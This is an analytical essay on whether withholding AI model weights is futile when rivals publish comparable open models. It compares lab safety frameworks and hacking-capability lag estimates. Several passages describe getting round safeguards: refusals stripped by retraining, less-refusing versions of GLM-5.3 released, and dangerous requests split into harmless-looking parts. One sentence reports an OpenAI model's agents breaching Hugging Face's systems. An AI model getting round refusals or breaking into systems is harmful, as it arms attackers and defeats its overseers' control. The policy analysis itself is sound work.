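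Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker privately searching public code for flaws, but hundreds of failures on somebody else's live system would probably attract attention.

The model usually failed because of general weaknesses. It managed time badly, misused its tools or abandoned a promising approach too early. Developers were already trying to fix these weaknesses in all their models for commercial reasons, so the reassuring result in hacking was likely to become outdated quickly.

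### What counted as already available

DeepSeek's R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking were good comparisons because anyone could download them, and neither OpenAI nor the US government could withdraw them from circulation. They were also foreign, so they would have counted even under the older export rule.

The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret. OpenAI controlled access to o3 and could watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. In biology, Wallace and colleagues also used a version without refusals, which customers could not get. They treated it as an upper limit on what an attacker might obtain by tricking the public version or splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. The comparison helps to show that gpt-oss fell below OpenAI's threshold for High capability, but it is weaker evidence that attackers already had the same help, since getting dangerous answers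 from a guarded service takes effort and may fail.

The set of rivals also changed during the work. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so only OpenAI's internal tests included them. Released weights stay in circulation indefinitely, but a comparison like this one covers only the models available in a particular month.

Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with existing technology more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do little to intervene once the weights were public. That could also be a reason for more caution, since a mistaken estimate matters more when nobody can correct it afterwards.

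Wallace and colleagues themselves raised the most serious objection, which is that a series of releases could gradually bring open models up to High or Critical capability without any one of them making a clear difference. If developers published only models that scored no more than three points above the best open one, ten releases could still raise the best open score by 30 points. Part 768 guards against a similar build-up through small licences. OpenAI had no equivalent rule, but Wallace and colleagues recommended that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as what it adds.

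They also warned that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace. Safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from retraining a model for certain tasks, and society would need to invest more broadly in technologies that make it more resilient to biological and cyber threats.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals' safeguards

The version of OpenAI's general safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, four months before gpt-oss, took rivals' behaviour into account. The framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the company's duties when a model reaches them. Under that version, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability, and also during development if the model has Critical capability.

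When it announced the new version, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would do so only if it first confirmed rigorously that the risks had changed, acknowledged the adjustment publicly, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

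Like the foreign availability rule, this clause applies after a rival has released something, not when OpenAI merely expects a release. But it treats American and foreign rivals alike, as does the Commerce Department's idea of worldwide availability. The consequence is also milder than decontrol, because OpenAI would relax its safeguards but keep some of them.

The third condition limits the clause most. If a rival has published weights that give everyone a dangerous capability, a second source may add little risk. But if the rival offers the capability only through a poorly safeguarded service, the government could still shut the service down, or the rival could fix it. OpenAI would be adding a source that might outlast the rival's, so it would have more trouble meeting the condition.

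Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism and cited a statement from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. One worry is that a single careless developer could lower everyone else's standards. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would limit that decline, but if the rival had almost no safeguards, nearly any restriction would satisfy the promise.

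*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the policy as a whole "isn't much of a commitment" and expresses some worry about its thresholds, especially for cyberattacks. If the requirements are already loose, OpenAI may seldom need the clause.

The policy may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By 18 August it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had concluded that another, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

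### Meta's change from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

Meta once used a test that depended directly on what others had released. Version 1.1 of its policy set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the attacks the policy described. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk.

The word "uniquely" means that a rival's release can change whether a model passes Meta's test. Suppose a rival has published a model that can guide a small group through making a known chemical weapon, and Meta has a new model that is just as good at it. Meta's model does not uniquely enable the attack, because the group could use the rival's model. Meta's model would have failed the test before the rival's release.

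The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, mostly replaces this test. A model is now "high" risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to an attack, and Meta must reduce the risk to moderate or lower before deployment. The group in the example could get substantial help from Meta's model even if the other model would have helped equally, so a rival's release no longer lets Meta's model pass the main test.

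Meta's definition of a critical model still uses the phrase "uniquely enable." A model is critical if deploying it could uniquely enable an attack and Meta cannot reduce the risk, or if continued development alone could substantially contribute to one. Meta will continue developing a critical model only if the risks are within acceptable levels. A rival's release can therefore still affect whether a model counts as critical, but a model that did not would probably still be high risk and need safeguards before deployment.

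Meta also changed the baseline it measures a model against. Its policy covers only outcomes that people cannot already achieve with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. For cyberattacks, it compares cost and time with what would be feasible if advanced AI did not exist. The baseline therefore excludes other companies' chatbots. This helps with the problem that Wallace and colleagues raised, because ten small improvements would add up instead of each one raising the baseline.

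Meta selects a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other companies', and tests them to anticipate a new model's risks. It includes the results in the report it publishes with each major release. The main threshold doesn't depend on these comparisons, but Meta's managers could give them considerable weight when they judge the remaining risk.

For an open-weight release, Meta assumes that attackers can retrain the model. It will train the model in dangerous fields itself to estimate the upper limit of what attackers could achieve, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This should make it hard for Meta to publish the weights of a high-risk model, because it would need a safeguard that survived retraining. Refusals are one of Meta's main safeguards in chemistry and biology, and Wallace and colleagues removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals.

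A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, criticised Meta's earlier policy as very high-level, with unpromising safeguards and what seemed a very high threshold for cyberattacks. The second version of the policy is more specific. If a model can solve at least 75 per cent of any category of simple hacking challenges within ten attempts, Meta treats it as high risk until it has passed harder tests. Meta prefers openness because outsiders can inspect an open model and its risks. That benefit remains when rivals such as DeepSeek have published models, because outsiders still need Meta's model in order to study it.

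### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Anthropic changed its policy in the other direction. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The main commitment did not depend on what other companies did. Anthropic replaced that approach with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, announced on 24 February 2026.

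Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasons that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

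Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation to explain the change. Both reasons describe conditions in 2026, but Anthropic's central argument is partly a forecast. It wrote that no company had yet paused while others raced ahead, but that this looked likely enough to prepare for. Under the foreign availability rule, such a forecast would have led to negotiations. Anthropic changed its commitment before the situation arose, while promising to press for common rules through industry groups and public policy.

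Some conditional commitments remain, mainly about "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could automate its entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Anthropic's finding | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
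| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed to do so |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises covers the case that worried Anthropic most, a close competitor with poor safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but has not committed to it.

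The older export law kept a control in place until the Secretary found foreign supply. Under Anthropic's policy, by contrast, a promise to delay takes effect only if the company has clear evidence that it is ahead, or strong evidence about how safe its competitors are. Companies keep their best unreleased models secret, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, which leaves it free to continue.

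The change angered people who had relied on the old policy. An Anthropic insider who had pushed for the new one defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explaining that the company had always been able to revise its commitments and had specifically warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar ones. But the writer conceded that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself, and that the company was responsible for this. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

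*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, makes a broader complaint. Many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth much. A comparison of models would not show this loss of trust. If a company gives up its restraint because competitors might not share it, those competitors have less reason to trust any later promise, and agreement becomes harder. Anthropic could reply that a promise it did not expect to keep would have damaged trust even more when it eventually broke it.

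Anthropic added rules for justifying its decisions by what other developers are doing. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how this affected its judgement, and what it has done to seek regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when its own models pose significant risks in absolute terms. For one of its biological thresholds, it compares a model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023, so later releases do not lower the measured danger.

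### Google DeepMind's language on industry-wide adoption

Google DeepMind agrees that one company's safeguards achieve less if others do not adopt them. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) states that certain measures would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection", and it calls the safety of advanced models a global public good.

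This passage explains why Google DeepMind wants common standards but gives no test for when the company may relax its own. In this it is closer to the 2018 export law's advice to use unilateral controls sparingly. Without a test, a rival's release does not automatically free Google DeepMind from its standards, but the company could also cite the passage to justify weaker safeguards without proving that the rival's model was comparable.

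Google DeepMind (2025) said it makes explicit decisions about whether a model's risks are acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework's April 2026 version, judged that version an improvement overall but called its new governance section thin. The reviewer objected that the company still relied on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

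### Who decides that a rival's model is comparable

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each have some procedure for taking rivals into account.

| | OpenAI | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Company leaders, on the advice of the internal Safety Advisory Group | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the comparison plays a major role |
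| Evidence | "Rigorous" confirmation, with no method given in the announcement | Tests of comparable models | What the company knows about competitors' models and safeguards |
| Publication | A public acknowledgement of any adjustment | A report with each major release, with redactions | A report every three to six months, with redactions |
| Review of the decision | No procedure given in the announcement | An updated report if circumstances materially change the assessment | A new assessment in later reports |

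Anthropic's procedure is the most demanding. The company must get an outside review of a report if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management, can also ask for a review. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish their disagreements. But Anthropic and its own oversight bodies still make the final decision, and the company can change the policy with its board's approval.

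The Commerce Department also had a stake in the outcome, since it promoted American exports. But the Defense Department could challenge its evidence, and Congress's auditors could examine its files and count its delays. AI companies make these decisions about their own products, and they gain commercially if they conclude that a rival has made a safeguard pointless. Meta's published tests are therefore useful, because other researchers can repeat at least some of them on open models, which they cannot do with a competitor's secret model.

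Commerce could also reimpose a control after a foreign supply ended. Similarly, a company can restore a filter on its own service, or stop selling access, if it has misjudged a rival. None of the review procedures in the table can undo the release of published weights. Meta would update its report and Anthropic would reassess the risk, but people who had downloaded the model would still have it.

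## Testing a decision to withhold weights against the four criteria

Because nobody can recall published weights, a developer has to compare its model with a rival's correctly before it releases anything. It can use the foreign availability criteria as a checklist. The Commerce Department asks whether an item is available-in-fact, comes from a non-US source, exists in sufficient quantity and is of comparable quality. A developer can ask whether the rival model exists now or people only expect it, whether it is independent of the developer's own releases, whether the people of concern can get it and run it, and whether it is comparable in the dangerous capability at issue.

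When a developer is deciding whether to withhold weights, the criterion of a non-US source becomes one of an independent source. A developer cannot stop others from publishing, so an American rival's published weights weaken its reasons for withholding as much as a Chinese rival's do. The developer should exclude only its own earlier releases and anything others have built from them. Otherwise it could publish a model and later cite the copies as a reason to publish a stronger one.

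For model weights, the question of whether people can get and run the model replaces the quantity criterion. Weights can be copied without limit, but running a large model requires expensive hardware or a hosting company willing to rent it out.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate was based on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index measures general ability, so an open model could catch up on it by improving at mathematics without becoming more useful to an attacker.

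The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' hacking ability directly. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI gave models 70 short tasks, some suited to a technically minded novice and others to an expert with ten years' experience. It also had the models attack simulated networks, including a company network where the attack took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI concluded that two Chinese open models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

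That range mostly describes the better of the two models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the simulated attack. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but it did worse on the simulated attack than a second-tier closed model released seven months earlier. AISI treated the simulated attack results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also thought its set-up slightly underestimated the open models because nobody had tried to get the most out of them.

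The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses its own benchmarks. In May, CAISI (2026) put V4-Pro about eight months behind in overall capability, much further than Epoch's average for the leading open models. In July, CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar to a closed model from December 2025 in overall capability and to one from February 2026 in hacking. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so it was about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. A developer that relied on the overall figure would have overestimated how long its lead in hacking would last.

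The newest estimates concern GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that CAISI placed the model about four months behind the American frontier in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at 6 to 7 months, using a version of the index restricted to hacking.

| Estimate | Open models | Lag | What it measures |
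|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months | Overall capability |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The leading models since January | 4 months on average | General benchmarks combined |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking | Overall capability and hacking separately |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | Short hacking tasks and simulated networks |
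| CAISI, September 2026, as reported by Kumari | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months | Hacking benchmarks combined |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Hacking benchmarks combined |

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. The disagreement over GLM-5.3 matters because, if both bodies counted back from its release date, they disagree about whether an open model has caught up with those jumps. A lag of four months puts GLM-5.3 level with the models of April, while a lag of six or seven months puts it level with those of January or February, before the jumps.

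### Publishing a frontier closed model

Suppose that in July 2026 Anthropic had considered publishing the weights of Mythos Preview, which it had offered only to trusted security teams. SecureWorld's *Alert*, an article on a security news site, argued that GLM-5.2 was already performing in the same range, so restricting Mythos did little to slow adversaries. The article's headline based this comparison on how well the models find bugs, but an attacker also needs a working exploit, a program that uses a bug to break in. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was "still significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

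The next candidate was Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI. Testers from both governments examined it in July, shortly before Moonshot released its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the testers gave the model 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It did not produce a full exploit for any of them, while the best models produced full exploits for 20 on average. On the 32-step simulated attack, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed one of its ten attempts. Kimi K3 was therefore a rival model that anyone would soon be able to download, but it was not comparable in the capability that had made Anthropic cautious.

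GLM-5.3 changed the answer within weeks. Kumari reports that Anthropic ran it on the same set of Chrome flaws and counted 50 full exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The two governments' testers scored each flaw once, so their results and Anthropic's are not directly comparable. Anthropic sells closed models and wants developers to put safeguards around strong hacking models, so it had an interest in presenting GLM-5.3 as dangerous, but it said its findings broadly matched CAISI's.

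By September, Anthropic could have argued that an open rival matched Mythos Preview at exploiting one browser engine. It would have needed more evidence for other kinds of hacking, where the results are mixed. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports Z.ai's own figures, which put its model slightly ahead of two leading closed models at finding flaws but behind both at exploiting them. Anthropic would also have needed separate comparisons in biology or any other dangerous field, because AISI's results cover only hacking.

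Independence is harder to judge because a developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weak results on exploits. If much of a Chinese model's ability came from Claude's answers, its developer would have depended partly on Anthropic's service, much as India's supercomputers depended partly on American chips. That dependence wouldn't affect the availability of weights that are already public, but it would affect forecasts of the next model, since Anthropic could try to stop the copying by watching for customers who collect answers in bulk.

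People who want to misuse GLM-5.3 can get it. Running it at home takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to Cornelißen, far more than an ordinary computer has, but a criminal group could buy or rent the equipment. Researchers at Epoch AI used the model to turn security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Within days of the launch, developers had also published versions that were less likely to refuse harmful requests.

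The test is easier to apply to a brand-new model. On 12 October 2026 Meta announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, and claimed that they rivalled the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*. If so, the measured lags imply that no open model was their equal. A comparable open model was only expected, which would not have been enough under the export rule. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* points out that Meta had released no performance data for Wonder, so outsiders could not check the claim.

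### Publishing an open model that only matches its rivals

Three days later Meta published the weights of a different model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) justifies the release on the grounds that everyone should be free to run advanced models and that open weights help safety work advance across the field. Meta did not argue that rivals had made withholding pointless, although it could have made a good case for that.

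Two models from other developers, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, were available to download by then. Both scored higher than Meta's Muse Spark Open on a test of coding agents, as did Alibaba's Qwen3.8, according to The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*. Muse Spark Open also needed more hardware than GLM-5.3. It has 816 billion parameters, and Meta's desktop setup for it joined two Apple computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Someone who could not run GLM-5.3 probably could not run Muse Spark Open either.

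It remains uncertain how the models compare in dangerous capabilities. Coding skill and hacking skill overlap, but a coding test doesn't measure ability in biology, and a model can trail its rivals in one field while leading in another. Meta said the model had met the thresholds its safety framework requires for release, and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Until outsiders can compare those results with tests of the Chinese models, they can accept the argument about hacking more readily than the one about biological weapons. Meta also gave the model extra safety training, but people with the weights can undo it.

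Z.ai had faced a harder decision in August, because GLM-5.3 was better at hacking than anything its open-weight rivals had published. Kimi K3 had completed no exploits on the test that GLM-5.3 passed 50 times, so Z.ai could not say that the capability was already available. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's security controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the company used the time for a safety evaluation with vetted partners. It published the weights on 28 August.

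An open-weight developer therefore can't assume that its model adds little just because others also publish theirs. The first company to publish a model with a new capability is in much the same position as the owner of a frontier closed model, even if closed models surpassed that capability months ago.

### Estimating what withholding averts

A simple formula shows how the answers combine. Withholding averts

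h(1 − a)L + kr

where *h* is the monthly harm from open release, *a* is the share of that harm that rivals' weights already allow, and *L* is the number of months until a rival publishes a match. The second term covers help to competitors, who can study published weights and learn from them. *r* is the number of months by which the release would speed up rivals' next model, and *k* is that model's monthly harm.

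Every number in this example is invented except the lag, *L*, which is 4 months, the figure from Epoch's general index and CAISI's hacking estimates. Suppose *h* is 10 units of harm a month, *a* is 0.6, *k* is 15 and *r* is 1. Rivals' weights already allow 6 of the 10 units, so release would add 4 a month for four months, or 16. Release would also bring the rivals' next model forward by a month, adding 15. Withholding therefore averts 31 units.

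| Change to the example | Harm averted |
|---|---|
| None | 31 |
| The lag is 7 months, the top of AISI's range | 43 |
| Rivals' weights already allow nine-tenths of the harm | 19 |
| Release would not speed up rivals | 16 |
| Rivals already match the model, but release would still speed up their next one | 15 |
| Rivals already match the model and would learn nothing from it | 0 |
| The monthly harm is 100 instead of 10 | 175 |

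People who say restraint is futile usually have in mind a case where withholding the weights prevents nothing. Meta's October release may have come close to that case for hacking, but a new frontier model is far from it, even with a lag of four months.

Almost half of the 31 units come from *r*, which none of the gap estimates measures. *r* is probably small when rivals already have a better model, and larger when the weights would reveal a method rivals have not worked out. A developer that kept its methods secret but sold access to the model might still lose some of its advantage through distillation.

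The monthly harm, *h*, is nearly as hard to estimate, and the answer depends on it most. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. But OpenAI sold access to GPT-5.5 through a service it could monitor, so experience with it is only a rough guide to the effects of open release. *h* should include only the harm beyond what people can already cause through the closed service.

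The formula also keeps *a* fixed until a rival catches up completely, but rivals publish better models along the way. If their share of the harm rose steadily from 0.6 to 1 over the four months, the first term would halve and the total would fall to 23. The lag also runs from the closed model's release, so a developer that waits three months before deciding has about one month left. A temporary delay such as Z.ai's averts only the harm that would have occurred during the delay. In the example, two weeks would avert about 2 units from the first term, plus any harm averted by slowing rivals down.

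Its largest omission is the benefit of release. Suppose open weights would give users and researchers benefits worth 20 units a month, and rivals' models already provide 60 per cent of them. Withholding then forgoes 8 units a month, or 32 over the four months. That is slightly more than the 31 it averts, so the developer should publish. Rivals' models reduce the value of publishing as well as the value of withholding, which people who argue from availability seldom mention. If a rival's free model can do everything that yours can, releasing yours gives attackers little, and gives everyone else little beyond more choice and competition.

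The formula also leaves out any lasting effect of a delay. It treats the harm after a rival catches up as the same as if the developer had published at the start, but defenders may have used the delay to make repairs. If four months of repairs cut later harm by 1 unit a month for two years, withholding would avert another 24 units. An expected value also doesn't show the chance of a catastrophe, which can differ greatly between two releases with the same average harm. A developer might reasonably give up a lot of ordinary benefit to avoid a catastrophe.

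Finally, a developer that calculates each release separately will miss the gradual build-up that OpenAI's researchers warned about when they tested gpt-oss.

### Where the analogy strains

A President who used the override could negotiate with other governments to end the foreign supply. A developer can't offer a rival trade concessions or threaten it with sanctions, and an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could violate antitrust law. It can, however, ask governments to act. After testing GLM-5.3, Anthropic argued that governments should independently test sufficiently capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors. Britain and the United States had already tested Kimi K3 together, but testing it gave them no power to block its release, and Moonshot later published the weights.

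A government's control also binds every company under its jurisdiction, while a developer binds only itself. If the United States restricted open weights, it would remove the whole American supply, and officials would need to ask only how much of it foreign developers could replace. When Meta withholds a model, other American developers can still publish theirs. Given the same foreign rivals, one firm's restraint is therefore more likely to be futile than a government's, and evidence that Meta alone can achieve little does not show that Congress could achieve little.

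The cost differs as well. An exporter who was refused a licence lost the whole sale, while a developer that withholds weights can still sell access through its own service and loses only the customers who want to run or modify the model themselves.

The largest difference from export control is that publishing weights is permanent. A developer that wrongly withholds a model can publish it a month later, losing a month's benefits, but it cannot take back weights it has already published. In 1985 Congress shifted the burden of proof towards the government, which made sense when officials could reverse a mistake. For weights, it seems better to put the burden on whoever wants to publish, at least when the capability is dangerous and the evidence about rivals is a few benchmark scores.

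Even if applied perfectly, the criteria would show only whether a control keeps a capability from someone. They do not weigh the benefits of exports, which Congress could leave out because it presumed that trade was worth having. They also do not account for refusing on principle to supply a dangerous tool, a reason that a developer may have as well as a government.

### Does restraint still matter?

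The most practical reason for withholding weights is that it gives defenders time. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as "a preparation time" in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before everyone has the same abilities. For example, Kumari reports that defenders in Anthropic's trusted programme used Mythos Preview to identify more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

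Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that open models also help defenders. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and he says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of SaferAI, a risk-assessment organisation, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

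Epoch's Firefox experiment supports Papadatos on this point. The fixes already existed, and the danger came from the delay before users received them. Giving Firefox's developers a better model would not by itself have eliminated that delay. More time would help if someone used it to deliver updates faster.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe thinks nobody can take the capability back, and that AI agents must be everywhere on defenders' networks before attackers learn to use them fully. He was writing about a model that was already public, and for such a model he is surely right. But it doesn't follow that the next, stronger model should be public too, since a developer can supply defenders through a closed service.

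A second reason for restraint is the example it sets. Papadatos says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", and a company that publishes them can hardly ask others not to. Z.ai's delay suggests that even a developer committed to open weights may accept some version of this norm. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with near-frontier hacking skills, but he did so three days after Z.ai announced the delay, so his warning cannot have prompted it. It is unknown whether earlier American caution did.

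Saif Khan, who helped design American export controls, and the security researcher Niels Provos argue, in SecureWorld's summary, that restricting American models does not slow the spread of these capabilities unless there is also a plan for comparable open models built by adversaries. Z.ai's two-week delay will do little to change their minds. But their objection does not rule out restraint that buys time to make such a plan.

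The third reason is that a company or country that still has something to withhold can offer to keep withholding it if others do the same. It loses that bargaining power once it has published everything. Anthropic's safety policy gives the opposing argument, that a careful company that stopped alone would fall behind. That argument is stronger against halting development than against withholding weights, because a company with an excellent closed model stays at the frontier and can presumably speak with as much authority as one that gives its model away.

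People who think withholding weights gives up too much often point first to influence. According to TechCentral.ie, Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, expects open models to dominate the industry and wants the centre of their development to stay in the United States. He expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes foreign adoption. An Indian Express editorial argued that the country whose models developers prefer could shape technical standards and the businesses around them.

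Wang's own company, Meta, offers a partial answer. It generally keeps its most advanced models closed, for security and performance reasons, and publishes good models from behind the frontier. Many users of open models want low prices and control over their own data, and an older model can provide both. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 for each task it reliably solved, compared with $15 for the closed model it matched, and V4-Pro cost 28 cents, compared with $12.50 for its closed counterpart. But Meta's compromise has a weakness, because three Chinese models beat Muse Spark Open as coding agents. If developers simply choose the best free model, America's second-best models may not win them over, and pressure to publish something closer to the frontier will grow.

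Withholding also hinders research, because some safety work requires the weights themselves, including work by UK AISI's Model Transparency team. A developer can meet part of this need by giving selected researchers access to the model. According to UK AISI and CAISI, government testers already had access to American companies' closed models with safeguards switched off. Small university groups are less likely to get such access, and they lose out unless they can study the same behaviour in a weaker open model.

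Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has suggested that it could also be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Secrecy does leave outsiders dependent on what a company chooses to tell them. Companies could solve most of that problem without releasing the weights by publishing test results and admitting independent evaluators, and Meta could start by publishing Wonder's scores.
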